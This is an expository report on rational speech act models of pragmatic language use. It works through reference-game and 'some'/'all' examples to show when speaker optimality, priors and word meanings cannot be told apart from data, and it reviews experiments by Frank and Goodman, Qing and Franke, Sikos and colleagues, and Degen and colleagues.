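# Telling what a speaker means from how rationally they speak: non-identifiability in rational speech act models

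## How rational speech act models work, and what non-identifiable means

Rational speech act (RSA) models are probabilistic models of how people use and understand language. The speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets words by considering why a speaker would have chosen them. Frank and Goodman (2012) set out the basic version in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, and linguists and psychologists have since extended it to vagueness, metaphor, hyperbole and politeness. The models build on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that talking is a kind of rational action. People read more into a remark than its words strictly mean because they assume the speaker is trying to be truthful and informative.

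Suppose Alex's flatmate reports that Alex ate some of the cookies. This sentence is the standard example in the field, and Degen (2023) builds her review, *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, around it. "Some" is true whether Alex ate one cookie or all of them. If the flatmate chooses her words with care, there are cookies left, because otherwise she would have said "all". But the jar may well be empty if she says whatever true thing comes to mind first. How much a listener should conclude therefore depends on how carefully she speaks. Her earlier remarks don't settle this, because they have the same two readings unless somebody checked the jar each time.

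A researcher who fits an RSA model to recorded speech is in the listener's position. The recorded speech may be just as probable from a careful speaker who meant one thing as from a careless speaker who meant another. If so, recording more speech will not help the researcher tell which speaker produced it.

### Three objects and four words

Rational speech act models are easiest to understand through a game like the one Frank and Goodman gave their participants. A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through this game in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, using three formulas, one for each imagined agent.

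At the bottom is the literal listener, L0, who knows only what the words mean:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is an object and u is a word. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is false. The prior, P(s), is the probability that the speaker has that object in mind before she speaks. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing each value by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, L0 gives each blue object a probability of 1/2 when he hears "blue", and he is certain which object she means when he hears "circle".

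The pragmatic speaker, S1, chooses her word by its effect on L0:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · U(u; s)), where U(u; s) = log L0(s | u) − C(u)

U is the usefulness of the word. It rises with the probability that L0 picks the right object and falls with C(u), the effort of saying the word. If that effort is zero for all four words, the formula reduces to L0(s | u) raised to the power α. The speaker's optimality, α, determines how strongly differences in usefulness affect her choice.

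The pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from the word to the object by Bayes' rule:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u | s)

When α = 1, the speaker chooses among true words in proportion to L0's chance of finding the object she means. If she means the blue circle, "blue" gives L0 a chance of 1/2 and "circle" a chance of 1, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give L0 a chance of 1/2, so she says each half the time. When L1 hears "blue", he therefore gives the blue square a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. He favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

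For other values of α only the speaker who means the blue circle (or, by symmetry, the green square) changes her habits. She gives "circle" a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of (1/2)^α. The chance that she says "circle", which it helps to call q, is

q = 1 / (1 + 2^(−α))

and she says "blue" with probability 1 − q. Put this into Bayes' rule, and L1 takes "blue" to mean the blue square with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1 − q), which simplifies to 1/(3 − 2q).

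| α | Speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" (q) | Listener takes "blue" to mean the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Each additional unit of α doubles the odds of "circle" over "blue", from 1 to 1 at α = 0 to 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random among the true words, so a listener who expects such a speaker learns only what the literal listener learns. (Strictly, the formula is undefined for false words at α = 0, because it multiplies zero by minus infinity. Scontras and colleagues show that with yes-or-no word meanings, truth can be written as a separate factor that α does not affect, which restricts the speaker to true words.) When α is infinite, the speaker always picks the best word, so "blue" can only mean the blue square.

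### Further rounds, and a warning about labels

Modellers can add a speaker S2 who chooses her words for L1 instead of L0, a listener L2 who reasons about S2, and so on. Recursion depth is the number of these speaker-and-listener rounds on top of the literal listener, so L1 has depth 1 and L2 has depth 2. In the four-word game at α = 1, further rounds change little. The probability that "blue" means the blue square is 0.60 at depth 1, 0.64 at depth 2 and 0.65 at depth 3. At α = 2 the same three depths give 0.71, 0.87 and 0.97. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) analyses the long-run behaviour of the recursion more generally, and finds that the fully informative use of words is an optimum when α is at least 1, and the least informative use is an optimum when α is below 1, so far as the word meanings permit it. Depth and α thus affect the same predictions, and Scontras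 and colleagues mention reports that the two trade off in fitted models. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the evidence on whether people go beyond depth 1 as mixed.

Authors number the levels differently, and some of the differences change the model's predictions. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, count speakers and listeners in one series, so their L2 is the L1 above and their S3 is S2. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (2015) and *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* both start from a literal speaker, who picks any true word at random. In the second paper, "L1" is a listener who reasons about that literal speaker. In the four-word game, this L1 would hear "blue" and give each blue object the same probability, whereas the L1 of Scontras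 and colleagues gives the square 0.6.

The names for α are misleading too. Frank and Goodman call it "decision noise", and *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* calls it a temperature, although a larger α means less noise. Naszádi and colleagues describe speakers with α = 1 as "fully rational", but in the table above, such a speaker with costless words chooses the worse word for the blue circle one time in three.

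### When data cannot decide

Qing and Franke ran the four-word game as a forced choice, and Franke reports their counts in *Bayesian data analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook. Of 180 listeners who heard the equivalent of "blue", 115 chose the blue square and 65 the blue circle. The usual measure of how well a given α accounts for these choices is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model with that α. At α = 0 each listener picks the square with probability 0.5, and at α = 1 with probability 0.6. The 180 choices are about 640 times as probable at α = 1 as at α = 0, which is evidence against the idea that people listen literally.

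This comparison works only if the two settings give different probabilities to at least some possible observations. A model is identifiable if distinct parameter values always yield distinct distributions of the data, as defined in *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026). If two settings give every possible observation the same probability, they are observationally equivalent. Their likelihoods are equal for any data, so no amount of that kind of data can favour one over the other. The parameter that differs between them is non-identifiable.

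Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* uses a bargaining example to show why this can cause harm. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder may turn down low offers because he resents unfair treatment, to a degree F, or because he expects to gain an amount I later from a reputation for toughness. In Clifton's model, he accepts an offer below 0.4 of the pot only if it exceeds F + I. The two motives affect his behaviour only through their sum, so a responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 refuses exactly the same offers as one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15.

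As long as the games go on as before, it doesn't matter which of them a proposer faces. It does matter in a game that both sides know to be a one-off, where reputation has no value and only F affects the response. A proposer who started out 90% confident that reputation was the main motive is still 90% confident after observing any number of games. He expects about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 from an offer just above 0.05, and 0.85 from the safe offer just above 0.15, so he makes the low offer. If resentment was the main motive, he gets nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, has the same problem.

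Weak identifiability is a milder problem, in which the settings predict different probabilities, but the differences are so small that only an impractically large sample would reveal them. Modellers in biology and engineering make a similar distinction between structural identifiability, which assumes unlimited perfect data, and practical identifiability, which *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats as a property of the model and the dataset together.

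Large values of α are hard to tell apart in practice, because q flattens out as it nears 1. The formula still gives a different q for every α, so enough data would always separate two values. But a speaker with α = 10 calls the blue circle "blue" only once in 1,025 mentions, and a speaker with α = 12 once in 4,097. If a researcher records 100 mentions of the blue circle and every one is "circle", the standard likelihood cut-off for a 95% interval rules out values of α below about 5.7. It rules out nothing above that, because the likelihood keeps rising slightly as α grows. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) counts a parameter as practically identifiable only if its interval has both a lower and an upper limit, and this interval has no upper limit.

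### What one gets to observe

The last example assumed that the researcher knew which object the speaker meant. Researchers often don't know this, and whether the data can determine α may depend on whether they do. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) describes non-identifiability as a property of a model together with a measurement scheme. In one of its examples, a model of two linked compartments, the parameters have a unique solution if one measures the central compartment, but a solution that is unique only among nearby values if one measures the peripheral compartment instead. Three measurement schemes matter for RSA models.

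The most informative data record each word together with the object the speaker meant. Experimenters collect them by pointing at an object and asking for a word. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that choices of this kind identify α, provided that the usefulness of each option is already fixed and that some menu contains options of unequal usefulness. In the four-word game, when the speaker means the blue circle, the logarithm of the odds of "circle" over "blue" is α · log 2, so α can be calculated directly from the odds. The second condition matters because a speaker who means the blue square chooses between two equally useful words, and her choices give no information about α, however many are collected.

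Real speakers' choices do not quite fit the model's assumption of a single α for both objects. In the counts that Franke reports, participants called the blue circle "circle" 135 times out of 144, which corresponds to an α of about 3.9, and the green square "green" 119 times out of 144, which corresponds to about 2.3. Franke suspects a general preference for shape words, which would raise the first figure and lower the second, and he adds a cost for colour words to test this.

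A recording or a text usually provides the words but not the objects the speakers meant. The frequency of "circle" depends both on how speakers choose words and on how often they mean the blue circle, and without the intended objects, the second quantity is another unknown.

α can also be estimated indirectly from the choices of listeners, who hear a word and pick an object. These choices measure how optimal listeners expect speakers to be, and speakers may fall short of that. Goodman and Frank make this distinction explicit. The theory is "rational" in that listeners assume speakers are rational, and how rational speakers really are is a separate question. Listeners' choices also depend on the prior. If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, the 115 choices out of 180 correspond to an α of about 1.3. Qing and Franke also asked people to guess the object after an unintelligible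 word, and of 240 guesses, 139 went to the green square, 71 to the blue circle and only 30 to the blue square. If L1 has these proportions as its prior, the same 115 choices correspond to an α of about 2.9.

Frank and Goodman had collected the same kinds of evidence from 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a known word. To measure the prior, a third group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word.

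### How modellers treat α

Frank and Goodman set α to 1 instead of estimating it, so they could describe their model as free of parameters. At this value, speakers choose words in proportion to how narrowly the words apply. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' mean bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. But a correlation measures how closely the bets rise and fall with the predictions, and it would stay high for many values of α near 1, so these results support the form of the model more than the choice of α.

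Most later work fits α to the data. Modellers start with a range they consider plausible, then use Bayes' rule to shift belief toward the values that make the observations most probable. Franke's range is 0 to 10. Scontras and colleagues, who review the practice, observe that most RSA models use values between 0 and 20. In their experience, α is usually between 1 and 50, and the plausible range depends on how the rest of the model is built.

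They also warn that the value of α generally can't be interpreted directly in theoretical terms. Word length gives some independent grounds for setting the cost of an utterance, but nothing comparable exists for α. Experimenters can't easily manipulate α either, because telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational may prompt pragmatic inferences of its own. This warning is slightly at odds with the common practice of calling α the speaker's rationality, which Goodman and Frank follow when they introduce it as a measure of how rational the speaker will be. Still, the caution seems right, given that one small experiment can yield values of 1.3, 2.3, 2.9 or 3.9.

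A negative α describes a speaker who prefers the less useful word. Scontras and colleagues advise anyone who needs a negative α for sensible predictions to suspect a fault in the model, and Franke's data contain such a case. Of 179 listeners who heard the equivalent of "square", 117 chose the green square and 62 the blue one. With equal priors, no α of 0 or more can produce a majority for the green square, and the value that matches the counts is about −4.1. A speaker with that α would call the green square "green" only about 6% of the time, but the actual speakers did so in 83% of cases. The fault is in the assumption of equal priors, because the green square stands out and people expect to hear about it. With the measured prior, the same counts correspond to an α of 2.0.

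The minus sign revealed the mistake here. For the listeners who heard "blue", the same mistaken prior moved the estimate from 2.9 to 1.3. Since 1.3 is well inside the usual range, nobody looking at the number alone would have had a reason to check it.

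## A four-word reference game in which the same utterances fit several intended meanings

Qing and Franke could correct their estimate of α because they had also asked people which object a speaker was likely to mean. An observer who has only a speaker's words can't do this. In the simplest version of the four-word game, he can't learn how carefully she chooses her words or how often she means each object.

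### Words without objects

Suppose the speaker means the blue circle and the green square with frequency p each, and the blue square with frequency 1 − 2p. The literal listener she imagines still treats the three objects as equally likely. The derivation and figures below are original to this report and based on the formulas of Scontras and colleagues, with word costs set to zero.

A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" with probability q, which rises from 1/2 at α = 0 to 1 for a perfect speaker. "Circle" is true of nothing else, so it makes up a share pq of all her words. The same goes for "green" and the green square. "Blue" can come from two objects. The blue circle contributes p(1 − q), and the blue square contributes half of its own frequency, because "blue" and "square" are equally useful for it:

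p(1 − q) + (1 − 2p)/2 = 1/2 − pq

"Square" has the same frequency, by the same reasoning. All four frequencies therefore depend on p and q only through their product. Once the observer knows how often the speaker says "circle", the frequencies of the other three words give no more information about p and q and are useful only for checking the model.

Suppose he finds that "circle" and "green" each make up 24% of the words, and "blue" and "square" 26% each. Then pq = 0.24, and each row of this table fits the recording perfectly:

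| α | q | Frequency of the blue circle (p) | Chance that "blue" means the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 77% |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.24 | 100% |

The last column is the blue square's contribution to "blue", 1/2 − p, divided by the total frequency of "blue", 0.26. In the top row, the speaker hardly ever means the blue square and says "blue" for the circle half the time, so "blue" nearly always means the circle. In the bottom row, she means the blue square 52% of the time and never says "blue" for anything else. An observer acting on the word "blue" would pick the circle in the top row and the square in the bottom row, but he could not learn which row he is in from any number of further recordings of this kind.

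An observer could get a single answer from the recording by assuming that the three objects are equally common. With p = 1/3, α is about 1.4 and there is a 64% chance that "blue" means the blue square. The recording alone doesn't determine either value, because both depend on the assumed p.

A second recording of the same speaker doesn't help much either, even if her topics have changed, because each new recording adds one measurement and one unknown, the new value of p. If "circle" and "green" each fall from 24% to 18%, the observer learns that p has fallen by a quarter, but it may have gone from 0.48 to 0.36 or from 0.24 to 0.18.

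A recording narrows the range of α if "circle" makes up more than 25% of the words. For example, since p can't exceed 1/2, a speaker who says "circle" 40% of the time must have a q of at least 0.8, and so an α of at least 2. Here "circle" makes up no more than 25% of the words, so every α from 0 upwards remains possible.

Degen notes that modellers disagree about whether the literal listener should have realistic prior beliefs. If the speaker imagines a literal listener who knows how common each object is, the two objects with a unique word are still symmetrical and α and p still trade off, but different pairs of values fit the recording. At α = 1 the recording now fits p = 0.40 instead of 0.36, and the chance that "blue" means the blue square drops from 54% to 38%. Some evidence supports a uniform literal listener instead. Stevens (2017), in *Biases and labeling in iterative pragmatic reasoning*,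 compared eight variants of the model with the choices of online players. In his best-fitting kind of model, a uniform literal listener gave an average error of 0.06 for speakers and 0.18 for listeners, against 0.09 and 0.22 for one with measured priors.

### What breaks the tie

The tie depends on the blue circle and the green square being equally common. Suppose instead that the speaker means the circle with frequency a and the green square with frequency b. "Circle" now has frequency aq and "green" has bq, so they differ by (a − b)q. The blue square adds equally to "blue" and "square", so these two words differ only by what the other objects contribute, (a − b)(1 − q). Dividing one difference by the other removes a and b:

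(blue − square) / (circle − green) = (1 − q)/q = 2^(−α)

In principle, the observer can calculate α from four word counts without ever seeing an object, but the calculation divides one small difference by another. With a = 0.40, b = 0.30 and α = 1, the expected frequencies are 28.3% for "blue", 25% for "square", 26.7% for "circle" and 20% for "green". The numerator is 0.033 and the denominator is 0.067, so the ratio is 1/2, as it should be.

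In a sample of 1,000 words, however, the top has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of about 0.023, so a true value of zero, which would mean a perfect speaker, is well within the margin of error. The sample is also consistent with a speaker who picks at random among true words. For her the top and bottom would be equal, and the observed gap of 0.033 between them has a standard error of 0.032. Α is therefore only weakly identifiable, since 1,000 words don't rule out any part of its range even when the speaker means some objects much more often than others. To estimate α to within half a unit, the observer would need roughly 19,000 words, or about 200 if he knew which object the speaker meant each time.

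Collecting that many words helps only if the model is exactly right that speakers who mean the blue square say "blue" and "square" equally often, because the ratio depends on it. In the counts Franke reports, people who had to name the blue square said "square" 81 times and "blue" 63 times. If the speaker in the example, who means the blue square 30% of the time, has the same mild preference for shape words, the ratio's numerator falls by 0.0375, from 0.033 to −0.004. No value of α can produce a negative ratio, and more data would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

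Finding out p another way, or learning the intended object for a few hundred words, is usually better. To measure what speakers like to talk about, Stevens asked people to choose any one of three shapes and describe it. When one shape had a colour of its own, 50% chose it, 33% chose the shape with a unique outline, and 17% chose the shape with nothing unique. When one shape was larger than the other two, only 26% chose it, while 50% chose the shape with a unique outline and 24% chose the remaining one. With striped and solid shapes, no more than 40% chose any one object. We therefore can't assume that a frequency measured on one display holds for another.

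### The same trade-off in listeners

When listeners hear a word and choose an object, researchers see their choices directly, but what the listeners expected beforehand is still mixed up with what they think of the speaker. By Bayes' rule, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" multiplies his prior odds of the blue square over the blue circle by

(1 + 2^α) / 2

This factor is 1 at α = 0, 1.5 at α = 1 and 2.5 at α = 2. A listener who picks the square 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. He may have started with even odds and assumed a speaker with α = 1, or he may have thought the square 60% likely from the start and learned nothing from the choice of word (α = 0). An experimenter has to measure the prior to tell these explanations apart. Frank and Goodman measured it, but they didn't test whether the prior and the literal meanings of the words could account for the listeners' bets without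 any reasoning about the speaker.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, made that comparison. They first sorted Frank and Goodman's trials. In about a third, the word was true of only one object, so the listener didn't need to reason about the speaker. In about 40%, reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity, and in about 8% it could only make one of three objects less likely. Only about 17% resembled "blue" in the four-word game, where reasoning about the speaker identifies a single object. A model with the correct word meanings will do well on the first group whatever it assumes about speakers. Without the trials in which the model predicted 0% or 100%, Frank and Goodman's correlation for listeners fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

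Sikos and colleagues then ran three online experiments, with one trial per person. The first had 3,374 participants after exclusions, most of which were for limited English. Each participant saw three objects, such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Some named a marked object, and some chose an object after hearing a word. The rest guessed the object after an incomprehensible message, and their guesses gave the prior. In eight of the 24 combinations of display and word, it mattered whether the listener reasoned about the speaker.

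Both models used the same measured prior. One was RSA with α = 1, and the other was a literal listener, which weighs the objects that fit the word by the prior alone. Sikos and colleagues point out that this is essentially RSA with α = 0. Across all conditions of the first experiment, the literal listener's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.89 and RSA's at 0.87. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.52 without the trivial predictions of 0% and 100%, and 0.84 and 0.69 in the eight conditions where the models' predictions differ. The literal listener's advantage was statistically significant in all three comparisons.

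Much of this advantage came from displays in which the prior and the pragmatic inference favour different objects. In one example, the display has two blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word is "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so a pragmatic listener with no prior preference should lean towards the boots. But 69% of people expected to hear about the mitt before any word was said, since it is the odd one out, and 79% chose it after "blue". From these averages, the literal listener predicts 69% for the mitt and RSA with α = 1 predicts about 58%. RSA favours the mitt only because the prior outweighs the inference from the speaker's choice of word. When Sikos and colleagues gave RSA a flat prior, its predictions for displays of this type correlated at −0.99 with people's choices.

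The displays that match the four-word game are the more direct test, and neither model did well on them. Sikos and colleagues repeated these displays in a second experiment with 1,440 participants and in a third with 811, which added a story about helping a bomb squad officer disarm a bomb. The story raised participants' ratings of how engaging the task was from 81 to 88 out of 100. The table shows how people divided their choices between the blue boot, which is the pragmatic answer, and the other object that fits the word. The α in the last column is this reference's own calculation from the factor given above. For the second experiment, it uses only the displays with boots and mitts.

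| Experiment and word | Prior guesses, blue boot : rival | Choices after the word, blue boot : rival | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "blue" | 37 : 36 | 49 : 51 | −0.2 |
| 1, "boot" | 37 : 27 | 46 : 54 | −2.0 |
| 2, "blue" | 35 : 30 | 64 : 36 | 1.0 |
| 2, "boot" | 35 : 35 | 45 : 55 | −0.7 |
| 3, "blue" | 27 : 38 | 61 : 39 | 1.8 |
| 3, "boot" | 27 : 35 | 37 : 64 | −1.0 |

Each value is based on about 90 to 240 people, and none of the negative values is reliably different from 0. The values for "blue" are above 0 in the second and third experiments, though only just in the second. People seem to draw the inference from colour words but not from shape words, and no single α describes both. Sikos and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a noun when they get only one word, so an adjective such as "blue" surprises them and makes them think again. They add that the basic RSA model has no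 obvious way to represent this, because a speaker model that makes adjectives less likely wouldn't make listeners reason harder about them.

The speakers, meanwhile, usually chose the unambiguous word. In the first experiment, 94% of speakers naming the blue mitt said "mitt" and 90% of those naming the green boot said "green", which correspond to α values of about 4 and 3 respectively. A listener who knew how these speakers behaved, and had the measured prior, would have chosen the blue boot about 85% of the time after "blue" and 90% after "boot". The real listeners chose it about half the time, so an estimate of the speakers' α based on the listeners' choices would have been badly wrong.

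### How far the result reaches

Sikos and colleagues did not fit α, but compared only the literal listener (α = 0) with RSA at α = 1. They argue that if the literal listener beats RSA at α = 1, it must also beat RSA at any higher value. That is plausible if the fit gets steadily worse on either side of a single best value, but that best value could still lie between 0 and 1. A listener with α = 0.4, for example, does reason about the speaker, though not very much. RSA also fitted the colour words significantly better than the literal listener did in the second experiment, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.26, so the literal listener was not better in every case.

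They acknowledge that their measure of the prior is also open to question. People who guess what an unintelligible speaker meant may already be thinking about what speakers tend to mention. The literal listener would then already include some reasoning about speakers, though not the reasoning about alternative words that RSA describes.

Defenders of RSA can also point out, following Scontras and colleagues, that a listener can make the pragmatic inference and still favour the other object if his prior for it was strong enough. The test is whether the word shifted his choice further towards the pragmatic answer than its literal meaning would have. After "square" in Qing and Franke's game, 65% of listeners chose the green square, which Sikos and colleagues take as a sign that salience was guiding them. But a literal listener with the measured prior would have chosen the blue square, the pragmatic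 answer, only 18% of the time, and the real listeners chose it 35% of the time. This defence doesn't work for the display with two blue boots and a mitt, where "blue" shifted people further towards the mitt, from 69% to 79%.

*Speak before you listen* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, comes closest to an answer. In the experiment, 120 people played both roles over 42 trials, half speaking first and half listening first. On the first trial for each word, people who had already been speakers chose the pragmatic object more often. Their choices correlated at 0.99 with RSA's predictions and at 0.85 with the literal listener's. For people who listened first, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.94, which do not differ reliably. More trials alone did not make people choose the pragmatic object more often, although over all trials RSA fitted better than the literal listener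 in both groups. This version of RSA used the speakers' actual word frequencies instead of an assumed α, so its success doesn't show that α = 1 was right.

It also leaves open what speaking had changed. Sikos and colleagues speculate that it taught people what being informative means in this game. On that account, the people who listened first hadn't thought about the speaker. But they may have assumed that she would say any true word that came to mind, and then learned from speaking that players choose more carefully. A listener who ignores the speaker and a listener who believes her α is 0 choose the same objects with the same probabilities, so the experimenters can't tell from people's choices which kind of listener they were.

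## "Some" and "all": word meaning against speaker optimality

Suppose somebody checks the cookie jar every time Alex's flatmate speaks, so the observer knows which state she wanted to convey. He didn't know this in the four-word game. But he still may not know exactly what her words mean. On the usual view, "some" is true but misleading when Alex ate all the cookies. Alternatively, "some" may fit that state badly, as "tall" badly fits a man of average height.

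This example has only two states, equally likely beforehand: Alex ate some but not all of the cookies, or he ate them all. The flatmate can say "some" or "all". If there are cookies left, "all" is false, so she always says "some". She has a choice only if he ate them all.

Consider first a careful speaker, with α = 4, for whom "some" is simply true of both states. A literal listener who hears "some" gives the "all" state a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "all" gives it 1. In an "all" situation, "some" therefore has a weight of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 against a weight of 1 for "all", and she says "some" with probability

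(1/16) / (1 + 1/16) = 1/17

Another speaker is casual, with α = 1, and for her "some" fits the "all" state only to degree 1/15. A literal listener who hears "some" and weighs the states by how well the word fits them gives the "all" state probability (1/15) / (1 + 1/15) = 1/16. Because α = 1, the speaker gives "some" a weight of 1/16 in the "all" state, against 1 for "all", so she too says "some" in one "all" situation out of 17.

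The two speakers are observationally equivalent in this game. Asking listeners doesn't distinguish them either, because a pragmatic listener who hears "some" from either speaker gives the "all" state a probability of 1/18. If "some" fits the "all" state to degree d, every speaker with (1 + 1/d)^α = 16 behaves the same way, for example one with α = 2 and d = 1/3. The observer learns nothing about α except that it is at most 4, since a higher value would require "some" to fit an empty jar better than a half-full one.

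### Sharper meanings or a more careful speaker

The speaker's formula raises the literal listener's probabilities to the power α. If we square those probabilities and halve α, the result should stay the same, except that squared probabilities no longer add up to 1 and have to be rescaled. In general, replace L0(s | u) by L0(s | u)^k / Z(u), where Z(u) is the sum of L0(s | u)^k over all states, and replace α by α/k. The weight of a word becomes

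[L0(s | u)^k / Z(u)]^(α/k) = L0(s | u)^α · Z(u)^(−α/k)

The first factor on the right is the original weight. The second depends on the word but not on the state. If it is the same for every word, it cancels out of the speaker's probabilities.

This happens in symmetric games. Suppose there are two pins, and "small" and "big" each fit the right pin to degree 0.8 and the wrong one to degree 0.2. With α = 2, the speaker prefers the right word by 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1. If we square the listener's probabilities and divide by their sum Z, which is 0.68 for both words, they become 16/17 and 1/17. A speaker with α = 1 then prefers the right word by the same 16 to 1.

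If Z differs between words, giving each word an utterance cost of −log Z(u) restores the original speaker exactly. A researcher who fits unrestricted graded meanings, α and a separate cost for every word therefore can't determine α from a single display, however many descriptions of it he collects. The cookie example doesn't need costs because the flatmate has only one word for the "some but not all" state. The literal listener must give the "all" state 1/16 and can give the other 15/16 to the "some but not all" state, where she has no choice of word.

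Yes-or-no meanings remove this freedom. If a word is true of several equally likely states, the literal listener gives each the same probability. Raising these probabilities to a power and rescaling them keeps them equal, so a sharper listener can't compensate for a lower α. The flatmate uses "some" in both states, so it must be true of both. She never says "all" when cookies are left, so "all" must be false there. When no cookies are left, the odds of her saying "all" rather than "some" are then 2^α, so if the odds are 16 to 1, α must be 4.

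This result also assumes that the words have no cost and that the literal listener finds the two states equally likely. A speaker with α = 1, strict meanings and a cost of log 8 (about 2.1) on "some" says "some" once in 17 times. Without that cost, α = 1 and strict meanings produce the same 1/17 if the literal listener expects an empty jar only one time in 16.

### Taking away the word "all"

A different context can distinguish the speakers. Suppose the flatmate can't say "all", and her only alternative to "some" is to say nothing. Silence carries no information, so the literal listener gives each state a probability of 1/2. For the careful speaker, "some" is only as good as silence, so she says it half the time. For the casual speaker, "some" is worse than silence in an "all" situation, because it leads the listener towards the wrong state. "Some" has a weight of 1/16 and silence has a weight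 of 1/2, so she says "some" with probability 1/9, or about 11%.

| α | Degree to which "some" fits "all" | Says "some" in "all" situations, alternative "all" | Same, alternative silence | Says "some" in "some but not all" situations, alternative silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/17 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1/17 | 33% | 64% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/17 | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | 1/15 | 1/17 | 11% | 65% |

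Twenty or thirty "all" situations would usually be enough to tell the top row from the bottom one, provided that α is the same in both contexts. If α can change, a result of 11% still rules out a costless speaker with strict meanings, because under strict meanings "some" and silence are equally useful at every α. A result of 50% doesn't rule out graded meanings, since a speaker with graded meanings would also produce it if her α dropped to 0 when "all" was taken away. A constant α is not a safe assumption, because no single value fitted Qing and Franke's speakers even within one game.

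Speaking also takes more effort than silence, and a penalty for that effort could bring the careful speaker down to 11%, but it would lower the figure in both kinds of situation. Whatever the penalty, the casual speaker's odds of "some" against silence are 15 times as high when there are cookies left as when there are none, so an experimenter should record both situations.

### Graded meanings fitted to real descriptions

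*When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) fitted graded meanings and α together, using many contexts for the same words, to explain why people say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. Suppose a display has a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin. With yes-or-no meanings, "small" and "small blue" both identify the target with certainty, so a speaker with no penalty for longer phrases has no preference between them. If "small" has a graded meaning, it leaves the listener some doubt, which adding "blue" reduces. People add unnecessary colour words much more often than unnecessary size words, which makes sense if colour words are more reliable.

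The data came from 58 pairs of people who played an online game, and from some pairs who dropped out. One player saw which object was the target and described it in a chat box, and the other clicked on an object. The display also held two to four other objects, and the experimenters varied how many shared the target's colour or size. Degen and colleagues analysed 2,076 descriptions. They estimated that size words fit to degree 0.79 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.80) and colour words to degree 0.88 (0.85 to 0.92). The weight on informativeness, which equals α when words have no cost, was 31.4 (30.7 to 34.5), and the estimated costs were close to zero. The correlation between the model's predictions and the observed proportions of each kind of description was 0.99 across conditions and 0.85 when the objects were considered separately.

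These estimates are narrow partly because the model tightly constrains the word meanings. All size words share one degree of fit, and all colour words share another. A word that fits the right object to degree x fits the wrong one to degree 1 − x, and the model multiplies the degrees for two-word descriptions. The varied displays also help narrow the estimates. The factor Z(u) depends on how many objects in the display match the word, so it changes between displays, and the costs can't absorb it because they are the same in every display.

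Even so, we can't judge how careful these speakers were from an α of 31.4, or compare it with an α from another model, without checking the rule that turns degrees into listener probabilities. The paper's formula makes the probabilities proportional to the degrees. With the worked example's degrees of 0.8 for size and 0.99 for colour, it would give the listener a 67% chance of finding the small blue pin after "small" and 80% after "small blue". The paper's table has 48% and 50%. Taking the exponential of each degree first gives the table's figures and makes the listener much less decisive. With this listener, a speaker needs α = 30 to say "small blue" 79% of the time, as in the table. With the printed formula, an α of about 8 is enough. Data of this kind could distinguish the two versions, because at α = 8 the printed formula predicts "big red" about half the time when "red" would do, against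 7% in the table.

### When every word has its own salience

In *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland also compared strict and graded meanings for quantity words by building them into models of speakers. People seem to use each quantity word as if it had a best example and fit other cases gradually less well. But Franke, in *Theory-driven probabilistic modeling of language use*, reports that a pragmatic model with strict meanings explains the data just as well.

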